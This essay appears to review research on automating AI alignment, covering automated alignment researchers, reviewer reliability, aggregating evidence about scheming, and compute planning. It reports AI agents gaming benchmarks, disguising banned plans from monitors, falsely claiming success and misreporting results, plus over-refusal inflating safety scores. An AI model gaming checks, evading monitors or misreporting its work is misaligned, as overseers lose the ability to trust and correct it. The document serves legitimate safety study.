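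| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

These percentages are for the benchmarks the AARs could see. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the AARs had worked on, which had two to seven billion parameters. Even the larger models had at most 14 billion, which is small by current standards.

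The methods also reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length in Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents a difficult conversation and a judge scores how the tested model behaves. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose the methods.

Most of the methods were refinements of published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the AARs' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour good responses over bad ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The study therefore shows that AARs can search quickly through variations on known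 ideas, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could find a new idea that a field has been missing.

### The 28 human researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each participant had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For each of the seven failures the participants worked on, the AARs' best method scored higher than the participants' ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours.

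The comparison favored the AARs. The people submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the AARs revised theirs over roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning idea look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

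The 6.4-hour average includes two failures for which every human idea scored zero, so the AARs only had to score above zero. On power seeking, the single human idea failed the check on general ability. The average for the other four failures was 8.6 hours.

On deception, Anthropic says the AARs closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each run, and the 20% is an average of every idea people submitted. The AARs' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

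The timings suggest that people's first ideas were quite good. Five AARs made about 150 attempts between them in at most 48 hours, so each attempt took no more than about 96 minutes on average. At that pace, the AARs made 30 or more attempts at fixing deception before they beat a person's untested idea.

Chen and colleagues gave a human idea to each of 30 new AAR runs, which did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own direction. Both groups had access to the same literature, and on deception the best human idea and the best AAR method used the same core technique, so the AARs may have learned little from the human ideas that they would not have found anyway.

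A fairer test would give people the same number of scored attempts, or compare their ideas with the AARs' first proposals. So far, the results support having people build the tests, AARs search for promising methods, and people refine those methods, but they do not show that AARs are better alignment researchers than people.

### Using a weaker Claude to align a stronger one

The alignment MVP plan depends on AI systems helping to align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8. The early copy had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. The AAR could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures at once.

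In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That figure is easy to misread, because Anthropic's procedure has to make a model behave well in many situations that these ten tests do not cover. The AAR also chose solutions by their Petri scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that teaches a model other skills. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against the student's 158. The run is encouraging evidence for one small step of the MVP plan, from a model to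 a slightly stronger one, on problems people already know how to measure.

### How often the AARs cheated

In August, an AI monitor read the full records of all 1,601 attempts, including the AARs' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an AAR had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an AAR tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewing monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

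Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate for April, but the cheating they described was more inventive. One AAR found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the AARs found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

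The 2.4% is a minimum, since it includes only the cheating the monitor found. If the monitor missed half the cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, which tests how well AI monitors find cheating in complete records of automated research. Every monitor tested missed many cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about its own monitor because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but the company warns that this may not be true of future models.

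Cheating can also be far more common. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of roughly 70% to 84% for three older models on a set of programming tasks. A planner should therefore measure the rate for each new combination of model and task rather than assume it will be close to 2.4%.

### How much time the AARs saved

The AARs sped up everything between choosing a test and finding a method that scored well on it. In August they surveyed the literature, then invented, programmed, trained and scored about 150 methods. If a person managed one attempt per working day, 150 attempts would take one person 30 weeks and five people six weeks. Five AARs made the 150 attempts in at most two days, about 20 times as fast as five people.

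The six weeks is a guess, and it leaves out the work people did before timing began, when they chose the failures and the models, wrote the rules and built the software. They also checked the benchmarks. Four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, with about 50 items to read per benchmark, comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items. At two minutes per item, reading them would take one person about two working weeks, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. In April, the researchers had to build three sets of tests, remove patterns that would give away the answers and do many trial runs.

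Suppose a team needs six weeks to prepare a project, six to search for a method and two to check the result. AARs that cut the search to two days reduce the total from 14 weeks to about 8.3, a compression factor of only 1.7. If the team can reuse its preparation for five searches, the total falls from 46 weeks to about 17 and the factor rises to 2.6. Even with unlimited reuse, the factor cannot exceed 3.5 if each result still takes two weeks to check.

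Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the AARs' methods than they would have spent inventing them, though they expect verification to become harder. They also conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People who can build reliable tests may therefore be more useful to a planner than more AARs.

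The AARs were this fast only because the experiments were short. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took two days, the AARs would need about 60 days for 30 rounds. People who needed an extra day to prepare each round would take 90 days, so the AARs would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The search also takes much more compute on larger models. In two further runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve AARs had eight chips each for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours per run, compared with about 75 hours of training for a typical run on a small model. The AARs improved all ten behaviours they worked on, but on the 72-billion-parameter model they found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

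### Signs that only the score is improving

The clearest warning is that a gain on one benchmark can disappear on another test of the same failure. Chen and colleagues let one team of AARs optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the model had become worse. Three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark also made large gains on it but, on average, almost none on tests they had not seen.

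The second test has to differ enough from the first that the same tricks don't work on both. In April, some of the AARs' tricks for mathematics and code also worked on harder held-out questions, because those questions had the same exploitable patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

It is also a bad sign if the benchmark score keeps rising while an independent measure levels off. Chen and colleagues ranked the AARs' methods for reducing deception by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking raised that to 8.1, making the model less safe even though its benchmark score had gone up. A method near the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the top-ranked method did no better, at 5.7. The researchers caution that four methods are too few to show that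 the gains stop.

More optimisation can widen the gap between success on the measured task and success on the real one. In *SpecBench*, this gap grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A planner can run an independent test at regular intervals and stop the search when only the AARs' own score is still improving.

Sometimes the model gets a better safety score by becoming less useful. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points, while the best one that passed every check got 21.6. The highest-scoring submission also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check in that run, 69 had made the model refuse too much. A safety score therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the model still helps with ordinary requests.

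Planners should also check what an AAR submitted. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that the team behind PostTrainBench, a benchmark for agents that train other models, had to re-audit its published rankings after discovering several kinds of cheating. Some agents had built training data around the held-out questions. Others had submitted a model that someone else had already trained to follow instructions, instead of the untrained one they were supposed to improve.

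Finally, researchers can remove whatever a method supposedly depends on and see if it still works. In the April experiment, they could have replaced the weak teacher's answers with random ones. A method that learned from the teacher should then fail. If the student still scored well, the AAR would have found a way to do the task without the teacher, which would not help people supervise a more capable system.

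## Checking research that has no clear test

Anthropic's AARs always had a score to improve, and people could check that score with a second test. A developer finally has to decide whether its next model is safe to release, and no such test exists for that question. Somebody has to weigh hundreds of results and combine them into a single judgement.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they usually do about whether a proof is valid. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

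Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) is about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks, so asking more people does not help. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so polling more of them would not have revealed the mistake.

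These tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the research. Even for a task that seems clear-cut, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, an agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a convincing situation, interpret ambiguous answers and decide what to report. A planner therefore can't simply give AI systems the tasks that have clear tests and keep the rest for people. If people write the final safety assessment, it will still depend on many small judgements that AI systems made.

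### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis and three co-authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a version of the alignment MVP plan that runs through many generations of AI agents. For each new generation, people and agents have to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If assessors give many systems a 2% chance of scheming, about 2% of them should turn out to be schemers.

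Their argument has six steps:

1. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.
2. No single proxy settles the question, so somebody has to combine many uncertain results, which often depend on the same assumptions.
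3. Both jobs are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. People will make errors in them that nobody notices, and so will AI systems that learned from people's judgements.
4. Reviewers will probably find the AI systems' errors harder to spot than human ones.
5. Trial and error may not correct the mistakes in time.
6. AI researchers therefore have to do these tasks well at the first attempt. Training them on human approval will not achieve that, since people sometimes approve of work that is wrong.

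If all this is right, a developer could release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it was safe, even though every AI researcher involved was honest. (A scheming researcher could also spoil the work on purpose.)

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how much of a real assessment consists of tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues give good examples of such tasks but do not estimate their share, which determines how likely the danger is. If a developer can find a few decisive experiments, it could reduce the danger by basing its case for release on them.

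Current models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures in which, on coding tasks that nobody could complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. People still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the figures are stronger evidence that AI systems produce misleading work than that reviewers will fail to notice it.

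### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Training AI researchers on human approval removes the errors that reviewers spot and leaves the ones they are worst at finding. Human scientists want approval too, but reviews don't directly change their brains the way training changes a model's weights.

AI systems also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that the model being tested can read. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look for it. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could also recognize a test from details that no reviewer would notice.

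Copies of one model also tend to share biases, as Trammell warned, and they can produce far more research than people do. When an assessment draws on thousands of results, there are more hidden connections between them, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will check each result less carefully.

A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow and therefore cannot check for mistakes. These arguments might use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from enormous amounts of data.

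These five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. Some of the problems look easier to manage than others. Reviewers can learn which strange mistakes a model tends to make, and a developer can have a different company's model check the work. The effect of training looks harder to manage, because if reviewers get better and developers train on their new verdicts, the remaining errors will again be the ones reviewers miss. As a precaution, developers could have a second group of reviewers whose verdicts they never use for training, just as Anthropic hid some benchmarks from its AARs.

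### Why trial and error may come too late

Science can progress despite a great deal of poor judgement because wrong ideas eventually fail tests. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. In alignment, researchers might not discover that an idea is wrong until someone releases a misaligned system.

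*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains the problem as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company could train an AI system to make money with a pretend share portfolio, then a real one, then a whole business, and would probably survive a few failures even when the system was running the business. The direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see if it causes a catastrophe. A safer measure, such as whether a piece of alignment research looks good to human evaluators, may have little to do with whether the research works.

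One reader replied that AI progress has been fast but very continuous, with smaller steps between models as companies release them more often. Leike agrees in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects automated alignment researchers to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, so developers can update their safeguards gradually. Most mistakes about a model might then show up as minor misbehaviour while the damage is still small. But he accepts that fuzzy tasks such as research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) could become the bottleneck.

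Small steps make trial and error more useful, but frequent releases leave less time for it. Suppose a widely used honesty test is flawed and other researchers need a year to discover this. A developer that releases a model every three months will have relied on the test four times by then. AI researchers could find the flaw sooner if they don't share the assumption behind it. Errors can also build up over generations. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is about 18%. After that mistake, the scheming system would help assess its successor.

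### Ten papers with one shared assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much difference a shared assumption could make.

Suppose the assessors start with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers each report a favourable result that is half as likely if the system is scheming as if it is not. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, so the final odds are 1 to 4,096 and the chance of scheming is about 0.02%.

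Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten results would be favourable whether or not the system was scheming. If q is the chance that the assumption is false and n is the number of papers, then

odds of scheming = 0.25 × [(1 − q) × (½)ⁿ + q]

With q = 0.1 and n = 10, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. The assessors who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 100, even though they read every paper correctly.

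| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | If there is a 10% chance of a false shared assumption | If there is a 1% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

After the first few papers, more research of the same kind barely reduces the risk. Going from ten papers to twenty lowers it from 2.5% to 2.4%, whereas testing the assumption until only 1% doubt remains lowers the risk to 0.3%. AI researchers make it easy to produce the next ten papers, so an organisation could report twice as much research and be hardly any safer.

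The 2.5% also assumes that a system which is not scheming always produces favourable results, but real tests sometimes raise false alarms. If a safe system passes each test 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time, each favourable paper halves the odds of scheming when the tests work. But even a safe system would pass all ten working tests only about 11% of the time. Ten passes out of ten therefore make it more likely that the tests would pass any system, and the chance of scheming comes out at about 11%. Assessors should be suspicious of a perfect record when the tests are expected to raise some false alarms.

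In practice, connections between papers are harder to see than one shared assumption, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but knowing two determines the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. A new system might learn gradient hacking (influencing its own training to keep its hidden aims), and every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

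### What happened when agents had no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for.

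The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. They did all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments. But the results were much worse, and the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents gave up good ideas too soon. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the model's internal workings could succeed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The same mistake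 would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might try six ways of finding signs of scheming and conclude that there were none.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it mixed the serious problems in with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

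This weakly supports OpenAI's original claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. The support is weak because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The graders also saw the errors easily, so these were not the kind that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. But these graders had spent months on the same questions. When AI researchers tackle a problem that nobody has worked through, no reviewer will be as well prepared.

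The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although this agent found better data and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since, so the study is more useful for deciding which skills a planner should test than for judging what the newest models can do.

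### How much detailed human direction helps

*Aligning Autoresearch* studied test design, a fuzzy task that matters a great deal for alignment. Researchers at Meta and several universities had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, build benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A good benchmark had to be difficult for other models and pass five quality checks, including one for whether it measured what it was supposed to.

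An AI agent built harder benchmarks when people gave it more direction. With none, it chose its own subject and produced a benchmark too easy to be of much use, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When people gave it a one-sentence goal, it built a benchmark testing whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism, and Opus 5 scored 83. When they gave it detailed instructions and selected source material for the same benchmark, Opus 5 scored 66. Detailed direction helped less with a benchmark about avoiding dead-end research ideas, where it lowered the score from 91 to 84.

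A third benchmark, on repairing faulty training code, had stopped getting harder by the fifth round. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one copy three practical instructions. In that copy, Muse Spark's own score on its benchmark fell to 64. In the copy that continued alone, the score ended at 88.

Only one run had no direction, and its subject differed from the others, so that comparison is rough. The detailed instructions also came with source material, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Muse Spark checked the quality of its own benchmarks, so a bias shared by the benchmarks and the checks could hide an error. Still, the checks caught problems that scores alone could not reveal, such as answers left in files the models could read. The practical lesson for planners is to budget for people who can write a detailed specification, because a sentence describing the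 goal achieved much less.

HackBench, the same study's test of AI monitors, required them to find the exact commands an agent used to cheat. All 169 records contained cheating, and in 128 of them a model had inserted it. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73% of the cheating commands in a record, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not cheating. The weakest monitor found a third. Because every record contained cheating, the test did not measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

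A monitor with this record can help people choose what to read first, but it cannot show that research is free of cheating. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the agents' instructions is easy and may help more. In the researchers' early trials, agents rarely cheated when given such instructions.

### Learning judgement from easier tasks

If people cannot reliably grade a task, they could train an AI system on one that is easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. Suppose they want an agent that designs experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can score those predictions exactly. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what makes models honest.

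An agent might also learn only what makes models pass those tests. If the tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design useless experiments. People would struggle to notice, because they could not judge such experiments to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues say researchers could either develop a theory that predicts how skills generalise, which Pachocki says the field lacks, or find a better way to judge the difficult task itself.

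Some developers hope that training models on a wider range of checkable tasks will give them good judgement in general. Models already write well, which seems to support this hope because writing has no clear test. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on that feedback directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence that models will do well on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

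### Breaking a judgement into parts

Scalable oversight tries to make the difficult judgement easier. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person may need to settle only the one disputed step it depends on. Other methods split a question into smaller ones, have people answer those, and combine the answers.

Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. An assessor may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much more capable system, and experts could easily disagree. Splitting the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

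Recombining the answers is another unsolved problem. In the example above, ten reviewers could each correctly report that the paper they checked halves the odds of scheming, and multiplying their answers would still understate the risk a hundredfold. Safety engineers can use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. Such a network would have given the right answer here only if someone had thought of the shared assumption and put a reasonable number on it.

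A reader of Griffin's post suggested having a different expert check each part of an alignment method, with a top mathematician checking the mathematics and engineers checking the software, but added that they wouldn't bet the world on it. Each expert could be right about their own part while nobody checked how the parts fit together.

### Condensing the research

AI researchers could produce more papers than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, designed to keep as much of the information as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the measure of how good the condensed version is.

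Reviewers could study five papers far more carefully than five thousand, and they would have fewer connections between papers to untangle. But this score rewards faithfulness to the original research, whether or not that research was right. If all five thousand papers relied on a false assumption, an excellent summary would repeat the error. Having an agent pick the most important existing papers has a similar weakness, since reviewers would have to trust its choice.

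A planner could ask for condensed studies that repeat the most important experiments with different methods and a different model, to test the original conclusions as well as reproduce them. This would take longer and use more computing power, but a disagreement with the original results would be informative.

### Trials on research with known answers

All these remedies need testing on questions that somebody can already answer, as in Carlsmith's string theory experiment. Experimenters can also test them on a finished alignment project that an AI system could not have seen in training. They give the system the notes and code from halfway through and compare its next steps with what the researchers did and found.

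*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers work with flaws they haven't been told about and counting how many they find. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones too. The proposal's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might. In the closest attempt so far, several teams of interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, investigated a model that somebody had tampered with.

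Trials of this kind are the best available evidence about a checking process, but they leave out the hardest cases. They can only use questions whose answers have been settled, so they favour questions that people are able to settle. *benchmarking real work* similarly concludes that tests based on everyday work probably cannot include the fuzziest tasks, such as exploratory research or writing a strategy. A process that fails on finished research is certainly not ready to judge whether to release a superintelligence, but one that passes may still get that question wrong.

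### Accepting, repeating or rejecting a result

No remedy is reliable enough to use alone, but a planner can set rules before the results arrive. The rules below are for research that will support a decision to release a system or give it more responsibility.

| Question | Accept | Repeat | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the test have failed? | It gives a bad result on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave | Nobody has tried it on such a model | It passes a model that researchers know misbehaves |
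| Does the evidence support the claim? | The claim covers only what the experiments tested | The data are small, artificial or hand-picked | The conclusion depends on a leap that the experiments cannot justify |
| Does the result hold up elsewhere? | A team using a different model and method agrees | All the evidence comes from one model or one method | A sound independent attempt contradicts it, and nobody can explain why |
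| Can people follow the record? | A reviewer can trace the result from the raw data to the conclusion | Some steps are missing or unclear | Cheating or false reporting affected the result |
| How good are the reviewers? | They find most of the errors that somebody planted in similar work | Nobody has measured this | They miss most of the planted errors, and no better reviewers are available |

A result should count towards an assessment only if it meets every condition in the "Accept" column. A single entry under "Reject" excludes it. Any other result goes back for more work, and until that work is done, the assessors treat it as a reason to investigate but not as a reason to lower their estimate of the risk. A quick review is usually enough for an experiment that only helps a team decide what to try next.

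A planner can use the last row to estimate the value of a review. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors without raising false alarms. A paper that passes still has about an 8% chance of containing one. If an equally good second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed, the chance falls to about 1.7%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the chance stays at about 8%.

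Assessors also need a rule for arguments that no human can follow. They might test predictions drawn from such an argument, but they shouldn't accept it just because several AI systems agree that it is correct. If the case for releasing a system depends on such an argument, the developer should keep the system unreleased while researchers look for a case that people can check.

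## Securing enough time and computing power

Researchers need time to look for better evidence before a system is released, but a developer with close competitors may be able to delay release by only a few months. The researchers also need staff and chips that the company could otherwise use to build its next model.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which help build the next ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are still safe to work with to improve safety methods, risk estimates and ways to restrain capability research. These improvements let people work safely with more capable systems, which can do more safety work. The safety loop can protect people either by outpacing the capability loop or by restraining it.

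Suppose alignment needs 30 more current-pace years of research, and capability research is 10 current-pace years away from a system that would be dangerous without it. If AI makes both fields ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after one year and the alignment research finishes after three. If AI makes alignment research only 5 times as fast and capability research 1.5 times as fast, alignment takes 6 years and the dangerous system takes about 6.7. The researchers now finish in time, although they are working at half the speed. They succeed if

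alignment speed-up ÷ capability speed-up > alignment years remaining ÷ capability years remaining

In this example, the speed-up in safety research has to be more than three times the speed-up in capability research. A company that reports a tenfold acceleration of its safety research therefore tells us little unless it also reports how much its capability research sped up.

The two speeds are not independent, because alignment researchers use the newest models too. A year's pause yields 1.3 years of progress at the current pace if developers stop when AI makes alignment research 1.3 times as fast, and 8 years if they stop when AI makes it 8 times as fast. Carlsmith calls the best point to stop a "sweet spot", where AI systems can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. He is not sure that it exists or that anyone could stay in it for long. Stopping there is also risky,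 because anyone who used the same systems for capability research could make rapid progress.

This argument favours saving restraint until late only if restraint is in limited supply. Carlsmith points out that early restraint may instead make later restraint easier, because an early pause gives governments and companies practice and lets them build the inspection systems they will need for a later one. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race ahead and stop at the last moment.

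### The speed each window requires

The table shows the average compression factor a plan needs if 30 years of work remain at the current pace, and if 54 years remain, as the earlier estimate suggested.

| Calendar time available | Factor needed for 30 years of work | Factor needed for 54 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 108 |
| 1 year | 30 | 54 |
| 2 years | 15 | 27 |
| 5 years | 6 | about 11 |
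| 10 years | 3 | 5.4 |

Because these are averages, researchers who start slowly need a larger speedup later. If they have one year and reach a factor of only 2 in the first six months, they complete one year's worth of work. Finishing the other 29 years' worth in the remaining six months would require a factor of 58.

In the worked examples of serial research, experiments and human review limited the speedup to factors of 7.9 and 3.7. At those speeds, 30 years of work would take about 3.8 or 8.1 years. Either would fit in a ten-year window, but finishing in one year would require AI to speed up almost everything, including the checking.

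Progress made before the window opens also counts. Five years at an average speedup of 2 would complete 10 of the 30 years of research and reduce the speedup needed in a final one-year window from 30 to 20. A speedup of 20 is still very high, but the reduction is a good reason to start before anyone has secured a pause.

### Reserving people and chips

A company can improve the ratio between the two loops without slowing capability research much by giving alignment a larger share of its existing resources. Suppose it spends 5% of its AI labour on alignment and the rest on capabilities, and that output in each field follows the power law with λ = 0.5. Raising alignment's share to 20% quadruples its labour and doubles its output. Capability research keeps 80% of the labour instead of 95%, so its output falls by only about 8%. The ratio of alignment output to capability output rises to about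 2.2 times its previous value.

Raising alignment's share further, to half the labour, would bring the ratio to 4.4 times its original level, but capability research would lose 27% of its output, which competitors would soon exploit. The calculation also assumes that extra labour is equally useful in both fields. Extra labour would not shorten a long chain of dependent steps in alignment, and buying chips would not give a company more people who are good at checking research. The company therefore has to reserve staff too, especially those who design tests and review results.

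A promise of computing power for safety should also separate alignment research from monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. The company needs that monitoring, but it mostly catches bad behaviour and adds little to knowledge about alignment. A promise of 20% of computing power "for safety" could go largely to monitoring and leave very little for research.

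Companies may not reserve enough time and computing power for alignment once AI systems can do the research. They already assign only a small minority of their human researchers to it. If they think competition justifies that now, they will probably think the same when the researchers are AI systems and the second-placed company is a few months behind. A company could answer that today's models are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when that changes. Outsiders would have more reason to believe this if the company had already moved some of its researchers to alignment.

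Alignment's share of the AI workforce might not need to rise, since even 5% of a huge workforce would do a lot of alignment research. But the other 95% would grow just as quickly, so the ratio of alignment to capability research would stay about the same unless something held capability research back. A shortage of chips for large training runs might slow capability research more than alignment research, but only while most alignment experiments stay small.

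### Spending a lead over competitors

A company that is ahead of its rivals can stop making its models more capable and use the lead for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of Plan C, which is designed for this situation. The plan assumes that a responsible company is in the lead, that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months, and that someone will overtake the company within 1 to 12 months.

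The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive. From then on, it treats its models as possible schemers, keeps them under control and tries to get as much safety research from them as it can. It pauses when the models are just capable enough to run AI development and safety research themselves if people could trust them. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands over the work, saving a little of the lead because the AI systems will need time to align their own successors.

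The company has reason to stop earlier if it cannot control models that capable, or if its lead is long enough for two pauses. If rivals make progress mainly by stealing its models and methods, slowing down early barely shortens its lead, because the rivals slow down as well. The company might develop more capable models before handing over if it could still control them and they would speed up the remaining research. According to the roadmap, they probably would not, since people would have to hold the models back until they understood the work.

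Suppose the lead is 12 months, the top of the range, and the pause takes nine of them. At a compression factor of 10, the company would get 7.5 years of alignment research at the current pace. To get 30 years, it would need a factor of 40. Plan C can therefore succeed only if alignment takes far less than 30 years of research, or if researchers have done most of the work before the pause. The proposal acknowledges that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". It recommends the plan as the best use of limited resources and predicts that real companies will do something less reasonable.

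They would also have the company use AI labour to gain more time. AI systems could design better ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers convincingly enough to make governments willing to act. If a plan starts with six months, even a modest chance of adding several years may be more valuable than another experiment.

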